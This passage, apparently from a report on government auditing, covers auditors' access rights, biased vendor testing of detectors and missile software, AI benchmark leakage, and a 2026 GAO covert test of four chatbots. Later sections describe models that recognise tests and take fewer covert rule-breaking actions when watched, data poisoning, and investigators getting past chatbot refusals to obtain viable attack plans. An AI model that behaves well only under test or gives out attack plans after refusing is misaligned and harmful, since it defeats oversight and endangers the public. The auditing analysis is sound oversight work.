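Congress added that wording after a dispute at the Justice Department. In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies treat as binding, concluded that the IG's right to "all records" did not override the confidentiality rules for wiretaps, grand juries and consumer credit reports. The department's IG could still obtain such material for many reviews, but only where an exception in those rules allowed it, so the department could examine the purpose of a review before deciding what its own auditor could see. Other IGs worried that their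 agencies would apply the same reasoning to other confidentiality laws. Under the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016, a confidentiality law no longer restricts an IG unless Congress has specifically said so.

Grand jury material remains a partial exception. An inspector general outside the Justice Department needs the attorney general's approval to see it. The attorney general has 15 days to decide and can refuse only on listed grounds, such as interference with a criminal investigation or a serious threat to national security. A refusal requires a written explanation to several congressional committees.

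The IG's right of access is stronger than the remedy for a refusal. If officials unreasonably withhold something, section 406 requires the IG to report it to the head of the agency, who may have ordered the refusal. The IG can also complain to Congress, but the section does not authorize a lawsuit against the agency.

Section 406 also gives IGs no general power to summon witnesses. An IG can put willing witnesses under oath, but usually cannot force anyone outside the government to talk. Most IGs who wanted to ask a developer's former engineer about a missing test result would depend on the engineer's goodwill. The U.S. Code makes an exception for the Defense Department's IG, who can subpoena witnesses other than federal employees after giving the attorney general seven days' notice. But the secretary of defense can stop that IG's audits and subpoenas if they require access to material the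 Code lists as sensitive, including operational plans and intelligence matters.

### When the records are wrong

Officials can answer a request promptly and still mislead the auditor. In July 2022 the Department of Veterans Affairs' IG reported that senior staff had given its reviewers inaccurate information about training on a new electronic health records system. The reviewers were examining how well the department had trained employees at its medical center in Spokane, Washington, the first to use the system, and had asked for data on employees' test results after the training. The IG found that the officials had been careless with the data, but did not conclude that they had intended to deceive anyone.

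The reviewers already had a right to the information, so a wider subpoena would not have prevented this. Whoever calculates a pass rate decides whose results to include and how many attempts to allow, and an auditor who receives only the final percentage cannot see those decisions. It is safer to ask for the individual results, the rules for excluding any of them, and the earlier versions of the summary, and then to repeat the calculation. To check Anthropic's claim that its filters cut the jailbreak success rate to 4.4 percent, an auditor would need the outcome of each of the 10,000 attempts and the records of any test runs that the company left out.

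### Refusals in 2025 and 2026

Agencies have resisted GAO under administrations of both parties. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026) gives two examples from the Biden years. The Education Department regularly delayed giving GAO information about its new student aid form until members of Congress intervened. When GAO studied the effects of a senator's 11-month hold on military promotions, none of the 12 generals, admirals and civilian defense leaders it approached would talk to its staff.

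Resistance has since become more open. In May 2025 Mark Paoletta, the White House budget office's general counsel, told GAO in a letter that the office would cooperate only in ways that did not "unduly impede" the president's agenda, according to Government Executive's *White House says it will cooperate with top watchdog only when it ...* (2025). He complained that GAO had about 50 open reviews involving his office, many of them into whether the administration was illegally withholding money Congress had appropriated. GAO disagreed and replied that only a small fraction of its work involved the budget office.

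A year later, GAO's leaders told employees that they were having "significant access issues". They said the budget office, the Small Business Administration and the departments of Housing and Urban Development, Commerce and Education were particularly uncooperative. For one study of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), GAO's analysts had to search court filings, official notices and press releases for facts the bureau would not provide. But GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS that "for most of our work, we're getting what we need". GAO does not track how many of its reviews run into access problems.

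GAO's *DOGE* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a refusal. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025, placed teams inside federal agencies to look for savings and modernize software. GAO spent 18 months trying to find out which computer systems the teams at six agencies could use, and whether those agencies had protected the data. The table combines GAO's findings with details from Bracken's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026).

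| Agency | Information on access to systems | Information on safeguards | Reason for withholding the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Various levels of access to eight systems | Privacy briefings for six team members and security training for four | Pending litigation or the nature of the information; "undue burden" |
| Education Department | Two of six team members had access, at an unstated level | Signed security rules from five of six team members | Pending litigation or the nature of the information |
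| Securities and Exchange Commission | Partial | One background check under way and another from 2017, with no confirmation that the person had passed | Pending litigation or the nature of the information |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial | None | GAO lacked authority for the audit |
| Small Business Administration | None | None | No response to requests |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | None | None | No response to requests |

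GAO established that the teams at four of the agencies had access to more than 23 systems, but not whether the teams could view personal information or change data. Auditors call something they could not see or test a scope limitation, and they must disclose it in their report. Here the limitation covered most of what Congress had asked, so Congress could not tell from the audit whether the data had been safe.

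NOAA's argument could apply to a lot of GAO's work. Democrats, including several ranking members (the senior minority-party members of committees), had requested the audit. NOAA's general counsel told GAO that GAO had no authority to conduct an audit for a ranking member. Section 717 does let committees, but not individual members, request an evaluation. However, it also lets the Comptroller General evaluate a program without a request, so it is hard to see why the source of this request should matter. GAO told the agencies that it had "ample statutory authority".

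The argument about litigation is somewhat stronger, because an agency facing lawsuits over DOGE might reasonably worry that its answers to GAO would end up in court. The health department raised a similar concern in another DOGE review, that what it told GAO might differ from what it provided in litigation, according to a Washington Post story carried by the Daily Herald. But section 716 contains no exception for pending lawsuits, and GAO said it had routinely obtained and protected this kind of security information.

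When GAO reviewed DOGE's own staff, White House officials said these employees received the same ethics and records training as their colleagues, but did not respond when GAO asked for the training records. Without those records, GAO could not confirm what the officials had said.

The Agriculture Department gave GAO even less. In July 2025 the department announced plans to move thousands of jobs from the Washington area to five hubs around the country. GAO's *Department of Agriculture*, released in November 2026, examined whether the department had first studied the effects on its services, workforce and taxpayers. The department did not respond to GAO's requests for its analysis, so GAO called the extent of any analysis "unknown" rather than claiming that there had been none. GAO could still report from other data that the department's workforce had fallen from about 91,000 in December 2024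 to about 73,000 in March 2026.

The agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, replied that she had deliberated for months and called the report "partisan shenanigans", Douglas (2026) reported in *US farm agency reorganization lacks transparency, federal watchdog says*. Two Democrats had requested the report. *Watchdog* (2026), in The Farmer's Exchange, reports more of her response. She pointed to public documents and to her deputy's testimony in Congress, cited half-empty buildings and a crumbling research center, and wrote that nobody needed "a special Washington-bred calculator" to see the waste. She also said recent hiring had brought the workforce to 93,674. These may be good reasons to reorganize, but GAO had asked what the department studied before it decided.

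In October a federal judge blocked the reorganization in a case brought by unions, but auditors cannot count on such lawsuits. GAO's leaders have advised staff to narrow their requests where possible, keep track of missed deadlines, and ask supervisors or members of Congress to put pressure on an agency. Pressure from Congress works best when the majority wants the answer. The requesters in these cases were in the minority, so the executive branch had little reason to expect a congressional subpoena if it ignored them.

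### What AI developers kept back

In October 2024 GAO published a study of how companies develop generative AI. Its staff reviewed technical literature and public documents and interviewed several leading developers. According to GAO's summary, they chose these developers partly because they had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Developers that had made no commitments might have been less willing to talk.

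The companies said they ran benchmark tests, which are standard sets of questions for measuring a model's abilities, and had teams of specialists review models before release. They also said they used red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and monitored how people used their products. Several said they tested for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity risks. GAO wrote that it "did not evaluate the efficacy of these practices". This was reasonable, since Congress had asked for a description, but it means the study is evidence only of what the companies said they did, not of how well it worked.

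GAO had more trouble getting information about training data, the text and other material from which a model learns. The developers told it little beyond what was in their model cards, the summaries they publish about their models. Many said that they used publicly available information from the internet and that the details were proprietary. They did not explain how they selected and filtered the data to comply with their own privacy and safety policies. Without that information, GAO wrote, "we cannot evaluate the efficacy of those processes". An expert told GAO that openness about training data had declined over time.

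This gap affects test results and safety as well as privacy and copyright. GAO noted that benchmark questions can leak into the training data, in which case a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers. An auditor who cannot search the data has no direct way to rule this out. Attackers can also plant material in public sources to change how a model behaves, which is called data poisoning. Sometimes they need only buy a few expired web domains that a dataset still draws on. A developer's claim to have filtered out dangerous or poisoned material is therefore a safety claim, and GAO could not check it.

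Full access would also have left some questions open, because training sets contain up to trillions of data points and GAO acknowledged that their size makes poisoning hard to detect. An auditor would have to examine samples, read the filtering code and look at what the filters had removed. The companies also had a serious reason to be careful. Their choice of data is commercially valuable, and GAO's duty of confidentiality under section 716 does not allow it to withhold records from Congress. A developer might be more willing to let auditors inspect the data on its own premises than to hand over a copy.

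The law required the Agriculture Department to answer GAO, but it did not require these companies to do so. GAO could not have obtained the training data by subpoena alone, because it had no existing right to the data for a subpoena to enforce.

The table below shows how the general access laws apply to a private AI developer. It leaves out newer statutes written for AI. The entry on GAO's subpoena extends the reasoning in the Merck case from drug costs to safety tests, and a court might set different limits on the subpoena power.

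| Power | Developer with a federal contract | Developer without one |
|---|---|---|
| GAO's right to agency records | Covers the contract, correspondence and any test results that the agency holds | Covers anything the developer has given an agency, unless an exemption applies |
| GAO's subpoena | Covers records open to GAO under the contract's access clause, which probably excludes general research and safety testing | None, unless another law or the developer's agreement gives GAO access |
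| GAO interviews and site visits at the company | Only if the contract, another law or the developer allows them | Only if another law or the developer allows them |
| IG's document subpoena | Covers records necessary for reviewing the agency's purchase or use of the model | Covers records necessary for reviewing some other agency program, but not a general safety check |
| IG's power to summon witnesses | Available to the Defense Department's IG for work on that department's programs; most other IGs rely on volunteers | The same, but a link to a defense program is harder to show |
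| Voluntary cooperation | The developer decides what to show beyond its legal duties | The developer decides what to show |

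## Checking whether the developer's own tests were fair

Auditors rarely run the test behind a technical claim. The developer, or the agency buying the product, has usually run it, and the auditors receive a test plan, some results and a report. They need to find out who chose the conditions, whether the vendor saw the test materials before the test, what the report leaves out, and whether the results would support the claim even if recorded honestly. GAO asked all of these questions about a radiation detector that the Department of Homeland Security wanted to install at American ports.

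### Practicing on the exam questions

Trucks and shipping containers entering the United States pass between portal monitors, which are large fixed radiation detectors. The monitors in use in 2007 could not identify the source of the radiation, so harmless cargo such as ceramic tiles and cat litter set them off, and an officer had to check it again with a second monitor and a handheld device. The Department of Homeland Security hoped that new monitors, called advanced spectroscopic portals, would distinguish tiles from highly enriched uranium. Its Domestic Nuclear Detection Office had signed contracts worth up to $1.2 billion with three vendors, but Congress barred full-scale purchases until the secretary certified that the monitors would bring "a significant increase in operational effectiveness".

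The detection office ran the key tests at the Nevada Test Site in February and March 2007, using real nuclear material. GAO's staff analyzed the plan and results, watched some of the testing and consulted experts from four national laboratories. That September, Gene Aloise, a GAO director, and Keith Rhodes, its chief technologist, told Congress that the office had used "biased test methods" (Aloise and Rhodes, 2007, *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*).

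Their main objection was to the "dry runs" and "dress rehearsals" before the formal tests. In these, the office sent nuclear materials through the monitors, along with shielding, which absorbs radiation, and masking materials, which hide dangerous radiation behind harmless radiation. The vendors recorded the signals and adjusted their software. They had already made these adjustments for almost all the materials and most of the combinations in the formal tests, a chance they would not have with a smuggler.

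GAO did not object to practice runs during development. At the hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, Rhodes compared the nuclear material to a candle with another candle in front of it. Engineers who know the brightness of both can subtract the front candle's light and see the one behind it. This is a good way to calibrate an instrument, but it does not show whether the instrument can find a candle behind an unfamiliar light. Rhodes wanted double-blind tests, in which neither the vendor nor the tester knows what is in the container.

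The two sides counted the overlap differently. The office's own diagram showed that nine of the 16 sources and masking materials in the practice runs reappeared in the formal tests. Aloise said the overlap included six of seven materials. Huban Gowadia, an assistant director of the office, replied that the vendors had seen only 26 of 90 configurations in advance, but her total apparently included later phases of testing. The office had told GAO that only the first phase would support certification, so the fairest measure is how much of that phase the vendors had already seen.

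The tests were also too easy. In November 2006, national laboratory officials had warned that the planned masking materials gave off too little radiation to hide nuclear material in a container. The office declined to add stronger ones because it could not get them before the planned certification date of June 26, 2007. It told GAO that its materials matched the average emissions of cargo at a New York terminal. But a smuggler can choose cargo that gives off more radiation than average. At one European port, a significant share of the cargo gave off more radiation than the average load that sets off an alarm.

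A developer can also make a new system look better by handicapping the existing one in tests. Customs officers who get an unclear reading from a handheld device must send the data to specialists for advice. The testers scored the existing system without this step.

The office's director, Vayl Oxford, disagreed that the tests were biased. Oxford (2007), in *Opening Statement of Mr. Vayl S. Oxford*, described a "very rigorous test campaign" of about 100,000 runs. He also warned the subcommittee against delaying progress "in the pursuit of perfection" while the existing monitors had known gaps. His point about delay is fair. The number of runs is less persuasive, because repeating an easy test makes the result more precise but doesn't show how the monitors would perform on a harder one.

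Oxford added that GAO had turned down an offer to review the first-phase plan before the tests began. If so, GAO gave up a chance to object while the office could still change the plan. Auditors have reason to be wary of such offers, though, because they may find it awkward to criticize a test they have approved.

### Five out of five

The office had also run a set of tests called Phase 3 to help vendors improve their software. The test plan said that these tests would not support certification. Oxford told the House subcommittee that the secretary should consider the results anyway, because withholding relevant information would be wrong. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2008) examined the office's report on the Phase 3 tests.

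Each Phase 3 test had one to ten runs, compared with 15 to 60 in Phase 1. The report said one monitor identified a source 50 percent of the time, but with so few runs, its true rate could have been anywhere from about 15 to 85 percent. Even five successes in five runs showed only that a monitor's true rate was probably at least 60 percent.

If a monitor succeeds on each run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, it will succeed on all *n* of them with probability *p*ⁿ. A monitor with a 60 percent success rate will therefore score five out of five about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08), so a perfect score on five runs can't rule out a success rate that low with much confidence. A monitor would need a success rate of about 96 percent to have the same chance of scoring 60 out of 60.

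The Phase 3 report repeatedly called the vendors' monitors "statistically indistinguishable", which a reader could easily take to mean equally good. But a handful of runs often can't distinguish monitors that are quite different. The summary also said that the new monitors' detection limits were as good as the old ones' or better, without mentioning that this result came from a single type of source. The old monitors had apparently done better with some other types. The summary said that the new monitors could identify sources behind "almost all but the thickest shielding" in the tests, but the tests used only light shielding.

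Homeland Security strongly disagreed with GAO, noting that a warning about the small samples appeared near the beginning of the report. GAO replied that the findings did not reflect that warning. GAO was right, because a busy official is likely to read the summary and skip the statistical discussion.

Sandia National Laboratories had meanwhile run its own blind tests and checked the office's results against the data. It concluded that the office's assessment "was not biased" and saw no sign that anyone had manipulated the monitors' performance. GAO had criticized the test methods but had not accused anyone of altering data, so Sandia's conclusions do not contradict GAO's.

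### What fairer tests found

The department tested the monitors again in 2008. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009) found that the department had fixed most of the earlier problems. The table compares the two rounds of testing.

| Question | 2007 tests | 2008 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Had the vendors practiced on the materials? | Yes, on almost all of them | No practice runs with the threat objects, and no vendor role in carrying out the tests |
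| Did the existing equipment get a fair trial? | Testers left out the specialists' advice | Customs officers used the handheld devices, and asking for advice counted as correct if there was a threat |
| Did the tests look for the monitors' limits? | Masking materials were too weak | Conditions ranged from easy to impossible, but no test combined shielding with masking |
| Who checked the detection office's work? | Customs and Energy Department officials complained of being left out | Customs decided how serious each fault was |

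The new monitors detected certain nuclear materials better than the old ones when the shielding was about as light as the government's threat guidance assumed. With slightly more shielding, both had difficulty. The guidance was partly circular. Officials told GAO that they had assumed light shielding because the old monitors could not detect those materials through anything heavier, rather than basing the assumption on what smugglers could do. A new monitor could therefore meet the department's criteria and still miss uranium behind heavier shielding. It would also cost about $822,000 over its lifetime, compared with $308,000 for an old one.

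Field trials went worse. Customs stopped one in February 2009 after two weeks because the new monitor was sending more cargo for a second inspection than the old equipment, when the department had bought it to send less. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013) reports that the monitors also failed field tests in 2009 and 2010. They raised too many false alarms over things like cat litter and granite, and sometimes did not turn on.

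The secretary canceled the program in October 2011. Government Executive's *Homeland Security cancels troubled radiation detector effort* (2011) reported that the department had spent roughly $230 million on it over five years. The cancellation avoided most of a planned cost of $2 billion to $3 billion. Physics Today's *DHS changes tack on radiation detection* reported that the detection office turned to equipment already on the market, a policy the office called "commercial first".

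In 2007, GAO said that the Nevada tests could not justify buying the monitors and recommended that the department wait for better evidence, though it did not predict these particular failures. GAO's page for *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2007) now lists that recommendation and three others as implemented. The delay gave Customs time to find faults that would have been much more expensive to discover after a full purchase.

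But GAO may have been too generous about the second round. It said the improvements made the results credible within the limited range of conditions tested. In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that shortcomings in the same tests made it hard to conclude how well the monitors were likely to perform. Auditors who have spent two years asking for a better test may judge the new one mainly by how much it has improved.

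### A third of the signals

The detector vendors had seen the questions early. In an older missile defense case, the dispute was over which answers the contractor had counted.

In the 1990s, the company TRW was writing software for a kill vehicle, a device that would intercept enemy warheads in space. The software had to tell warheads from decoys. Nira Schwartz, an engineer at TRW, reported in February 1996 that a planned addition to the software could not extract the features it needed from the targets' signals. TRW fired her the next month. She sued the company under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and share any money recovered. She later added a claim that TRW had misrepresented its software's performance in a June 1997 flight test.

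GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) examined what TRW and Boeing, the lead contractor on the kill vehicle, had told the government. The contractors claimed that the software had picked out the mock warhead in their post-flight analysis. In April 1998 they disclosed in writing that this analysis had used only about a third of the target signals. TRW had also cut the software's reference data, which described what to look for, to match the signals TRW kept. Fox News' *GAO* reported that the analysis used about 12 seconds of data out of more than 60. The contractors had left out a part near the end of the flight, when the software had begun to mistake a decoy for the warhead.

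Discarding data from a faulty sensor can be justified, and this sensor had malfunctioned. But engineers should decide what to exclude before they know which data help their case. Otherwise an auditor cannot tell whether they removed data because the measurements were wrong or because the results were unfavorable.

The contractors had also called the test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent", although the sensor often detected targets that were not there. GAO concluded that the contractors' reports, taken together, had let the project office understand the main results and problems. It criticized the undefined praise because readers could interpret it differently. GAO found no fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*. The Pentagon and the contractors called GAO's report irrelevant because the government had since chosen another design.

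Two groups of experts had already looked at Schwartz's allegations. Nichols Research, a contractor that helped the Army oversee the project, tested the software on simulated warheads and decoys. It found that the software met its requirements in nearly all cases, but Nichols had given the software perfectly accurate information about how each object would look. Nichols had also planned to use the real flight data but lacked the resources.

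A Pentagon investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the program office turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, a group of scientists from federally funded research centers. The team, which had two months, ran important parts of the software on the flight data and got essentially the same results as TRW, but it did not process the raw data or develop its own reference data. GAO wrote that neither Nichols nor the team had "definitively proved or disproved" TRW's claim. The Justice Department had relied mainly on their two reports when it declined in March 1999 to join the lawsuit.

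Theodore Postol, who had also challenged the Patriot's record, accused the engineering team of helping to hide a failed test by accepting the contractors' selection of data. A team member told GAO that using this data was appropriate because Schwartz had not accused the contractors of tampering with the raw data or using improper reference data. This may be a reasonable answer to her lawsuit, but it does not answer the wider objection, because the team checked TRW's calculation without checking how the data had been selected. If the contractors got a good result by choosing favorable data, anyone who starts from the same data is likely to get it too.

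GAO did not treat the team's report as proof, and it explained what the team had left undone. But GAO did not determine whether the software had worked, so Congress still lacked a clear answer.

### Test results without a passing grade

Even fair tests may be of little use if nobody has decided what result would be good enough. GAO found this problem in 2015 when it reviewed BioWatch, a network of air samplers in more than 30 American metropolitan areas. Workers collect the samplers' filters, and laboratories check them for dangerous pathogens.

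Homeland Security officials said that BioWatch could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. The department had commissioned several tests of the system but had never specified how well it needed to perform to do so. A test might show how much of a pathogen a sampler needed to collect, but not whether that was sensitive enough to detect such an attack. Officials cited computer modeling studies, but those studies were not designed to combine the test results with the models and assess the whole system.

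Some of the gaps arose because the testers could not release live pathogens over a city, so they used sealed chambers and harmless substitutes. GAO accepted that direct testing was impossible but wanted the department to account for all the uncertainty this created. It recommended that the department hold off on upgrades until it had established what the existing system could do.

AI developers have much the same difficulty with biological risk. They cannot ask volunteers to carry out an attack with a model's help, so they use question sets and harmless laboratory tasks. An auditor should ask which score would have led the company to call the model dangerous, and whether the company chose that score before it saw the results.

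### Leaked questions and missing results in AI tests

The detector vendors' practice runs closely resemble the leaking of benchmark questions into training data, which GAO noted in its study of AI developers and which can happen unintentionally. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) looked for signs of such leaks in a popular benchmark built from real software faults. They gave models a description of each fault but not the code, and asked which file contained it. The highest accuracy was 76 percent on the benchmark's faults and 53 percent on faults from projects outside it. The gap suggests that models had memorized some of the material, although they may also have known the benchmark's projects better for other reasons.

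To deal with leaked questions, auditors can do what Rhodes wanted for the detectors and test with material the vendor has not seen. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of simply validating the ones a company has chosen, and protect those criteria against gaming. New questions soon lose their value, though, because a company that receives them during one audit could train on them before the next.

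Selective reporting also has a close equivalent in AI testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If a company tests many versions and publishes only the best score, that score will be partly luck, even if all the versions are equally good. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper's analysis. Here too, an auditor would need the company's records of its unpublished runs.

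These questions also apply to Anthropic's report that its filters had cut the jailbreak success rate to 4.4 percent. With 10,000 attempts, the margin of error from chance alone is about 0.4 percentage points, so this test avoids the problem with the small Phase 3 samples. But that margin applies only to prompts like those tested, and an auditor would also want to know whether Anthropic had used similar prompts to build the filters.

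### When a model can recognize a test

Some AI models can tell a test from ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models were given records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from a test. The best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

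*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) found evidence that some models behave differently when they know they are being tested, though a model that recognizes a test when asked will not necessarily do so. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, when they were aware of being tested. A good result on such a test might therefore mean that the model is safe, or only that it behaves well when it recognizes a test.

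GAO did not have this problem with the radiation monitors, the missile software or BioWatch. A portal monitor responds to the radiation that reaches it, whether or not it is being tested. The vendors could prepare for the Nevada tests, but their machines could not detect that they were being tested and become more sensitive. An auditor who knew the materials, settings and procedure had most of the information needed to judge whether the results would hold elsewhere.

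Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison. Their software recognized official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote it to do that, so investigators could look for the code and the people who ordered it. But during training, a language model may learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without any engineer intending it, so there may be no such code or written order to find.

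This also changes what a blind test has to achieve. Rhodes wanted neither the vendor nor the tester to know what was in the container. With an AI model, the auditor may also have to keep the model from recognizing the test, which requires tasks that look like real work. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to safeguard "ecological validity", meaning that test conditions should resemble real use. For the detectors, that mostly meant using realistic cargo, but an auditor testing a model may also have to avoid details that no engineer would think important, such as an unusually tidy set of files or a dilemma that seems too convenient.

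An auditor can ask a developer how often a model's written reasoning mentioned a test, and whether the model behaved differently in those cases. The answer would be useful but incomplete, because a model can act on something it has not written down. The auditor would also need to compare the test results with records of the model's behavior in ordinary use. Those records contain customers' private conversations, so a developer would have good reason to be careful about sharing them.

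## Testing in secret

People who know that a test is coming can prepare for it. Radiation detector vendors tuned their software to the test materials, and a licensing clerk who knows that an auditor sent an application will probably read it with unusual care. In a covert test, the auditor poses as an ordinary user, customer or applicant and gets the same treatment as anyone else. Auditors can also test a company this way when they have no right to see its records. GAO could not make AI developers describe their training data, but its staff can test a chatbot by opening an ordinary account.

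### Authority and limits

A private citizen who lied to a federal regulator to get a license would probably be committing a crime, so covert testers need official backing. Sections 716 and 717 of title 31, which give GAO access to records and the power to evaluate programs, do not mention covert tests. GAO treats such tests as one way to carry out its general duties, and its investigators follow standards written by CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general. The Inspector General Act lets an inspector general make any investigation of its agency's programs that it judges "necessary or desirable". These provisions do not specify how far a tester may go, which leaves auditors to set many of the limits themselves.

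GAO's tests of licensing for radioactive material show some of those limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and many state governments license firms to use such material, which a terrorist could put in a "dirty bomb". In 2007 GAO reported that it had invented two firms to apply for licenses. The commission licensed one within 28 days without visiting it, and suppliers who saw an altered copy of the license agreed to sell the firm more than the real one allowed. GAO applied to Maryland for the other firm's license but withdrew the application after state officials said they would inspect the premises.

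GAO later repeated the test. In 2016 it reported that regulators had turned away two of three new fictitious firms but licensed the third. In 2022 it reported that two vendors had accepted forged licenses and shipped material, which GAO's investigators refused and sent back. In the 2007 case, GAO told the commission its findings before publishing them, so the commission had time to suspend licensing and change its procedures.

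The one license GAO obtained in its 2016 test proved that a fictitious firm could get one. The test can't show how often such firms would succeed, because GAO tried only three and designed them itself. The 2007 test also pointed to the missing check, a site visit, which Maryland planned and the commission did not.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general ran a larger series of tests at airport checkpoints. Undercover testers tried to carry fake weapons and explosives past the screeners and succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, according to results leaked to the press in June 2015. In one attempt, an alarm went off, but the screener who searched the tester did not find the fake explosive. The inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that November that his latest round of tests, at eight airports, had found failures in the technology, the procedures and the screeners' work. He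 kept the detailed results classified because they could have helped a real attacker.

Seventy attempts are enough to estimate a failure rate, at least for the methods these testers used. An auditor should also follow each test through to the end, because a tester who stopped when the alarm sounded would have recorded a success for the checkpoint.

An auditor who tests a government program in secret can usually ask openly for the file afterwards. In late 2024 GAO obtained subsidized health insurance worth about $2,300 a month for four fake applicants, none of whom had submitted the required information on citizenship and income, according to GRIP's *GAO report reveals ACA exchanges vulnerable to fraud*. The missing information shows which check failed. GAO has no such right to a private AI company's files, so it may be able to show that a safeguard can fail but not find out why.

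### Four chatbots, two scenarios

In spring 2026, GAO covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini after Senator Maggie Hassan, the ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, asked it to review malicious uses of AI. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) is dated October 16 and was released on November 18.

GAO picked these four because usage statistics showed they were the most used generative AI platforms as of April 2026. This was a sensible way to find the products that most people can reach, but it leaves out models that people download and run on their own computers, where no company can close an account.

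GAO talked with experts before choosing the two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labeled the platforms A to D so that readers could not tell which company's product had produced which result. It tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

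The random assignment protects GAO from the charge that it deliberately gave one company a harder or more alarming scenario, but it does not make the platforms comparable. If one of the platforms given the bomb scenario had resisted and both of those given the grid scenario had not, the reason could have been the platform, the scenario or luck.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the report, gives further details. The investigators posed undercover as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They had decided in advance to end a test when a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. This was a good rule, because a team with no time limit could keep going until it succeeded and then report only the success.

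All four platforms produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals, removal of information or account suspension, but the investigators then bypassed them.

GAO warned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so the result may not apply to a novice. The undercover identity changed what the platform could infer about the user, but the person typing was still a professional investigator.

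Some models can recognize a test from the conversation itself, even when the company's staff don't know about it. GAO's result therefore shows what these testers could get, which may differ from what a real attacker would get.

### Checking whether the plans were real

A chatbot can produce a confident, detailed plan that would not work, so GAO had to check the answers it collected. It worked with experts to decide which parts of the plans it could safely validate, then checked those parts through research, surveillance and interviews. The experts included a bomb squad commander and, according to Brinsa, a director at an association of electric companies. Investigators also visited the places the platforms had suggested. They did not build a device, and GAO acknowledged that safety concerns and limited time had kept it from verifying every step.

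GAO defined a plan as viable if someone using the information could probably carry it out, according to a passage Brinsa quotes. Meeting this definition is easier than carrying out a successful attack, which would also depend on the weather, the traffic and the police. It is still a much stronger test than reading the answers and judging them alarming, which is often all people do to show that a chatbot has said something dangerous.

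The site visits also turned up mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one platform had put roads in the wrong place, and that in another case the investigators found an obstacle that would have made part of the plan difficult. An attacker who visited the site could have noticed these errors as easily as GAO did. But they are evidence that the user would have had to do some work, and that an attacker who trusted the output without checking it might have failed.

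### The missing comparison with a search engine

GAO wrote on the report's web page that the information "wasn't new". In its view, the danger was that the platforms could assemble it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO measured how long the task took with the platforms, but to support the comparison it would also have needed to know how long the same task takes without a chatbot.

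GAO's summary of its methods lists prompts, research, surveillance and interviews, but no comparison group that used an ordinary search engine. The web page also gives no source for "weeks or months". The figure may well be right, and the experts GAO consulted would be well placed to estimate it, but such an estimate is weaker evidence than the rest of the study, and it bears on the most important policy question. If a determined person could assemble the same plan from public websites in two days, better safeguards on chatbots would prevent fewer attacks than the report might lead readers to expect.

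An investigator with similar experience could have tried each scenario using a search engine, under the same limit of 24 working hours. Two such attempts would have shown whether the chatbots made a noticeable difference, though not precisely how much they helped.

### What four successes can prove

A single success disproves the claim that nobody can get past a platform's safeguards. GAO succeeded on all four platforms using accounts that any member of the public could open, which also disproves the weaker claim that only a specialist laboratory could do it.

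But four successes do not establish a failure rate, which would take many more attempts, or support a ranking. GAO acknowledges in its report that the sample was not statistically significant, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the press coverage. Four successes in four attempts make it unlikely that GAO was merely lucky, but they do not show whether one user in two or nine in ten would have succeeded, or whether the platforms would have done better in another scenario.

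Press coverage differed over whether the safeguards had "failed", the word that GAO's Kevin Walsh used. All four worked if a safeguard only has to notice a dangerous request, but none kept the user from getting the information. Walsh's word describes the outcome better, because a refusal does little good if the user gets the answer later in the day, just as the airport alarm did little good when the search that followed it found nothing.

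OpenAI counted in a different way. It told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and that three of them fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. That is fewer than one in a hundred. The figure is compatible with GAO's finding, because a user can ask again. If each response had a 3 in 325 chance of breaking the policy, independently of the others, a user who received 100 responses would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing at least one that did:

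1 − (1 − 3/325)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.60

This is only an illustration, because real responses in a conversation are not independent. OpenAI also judged each response against its own policy, while GAO asked what a person could do with all the responses together, which is closer to what the public cares about. A company's report of a very low rate of bad answers and an auditor's report of complete failure can therefore both be accurate.

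### The companies' answers

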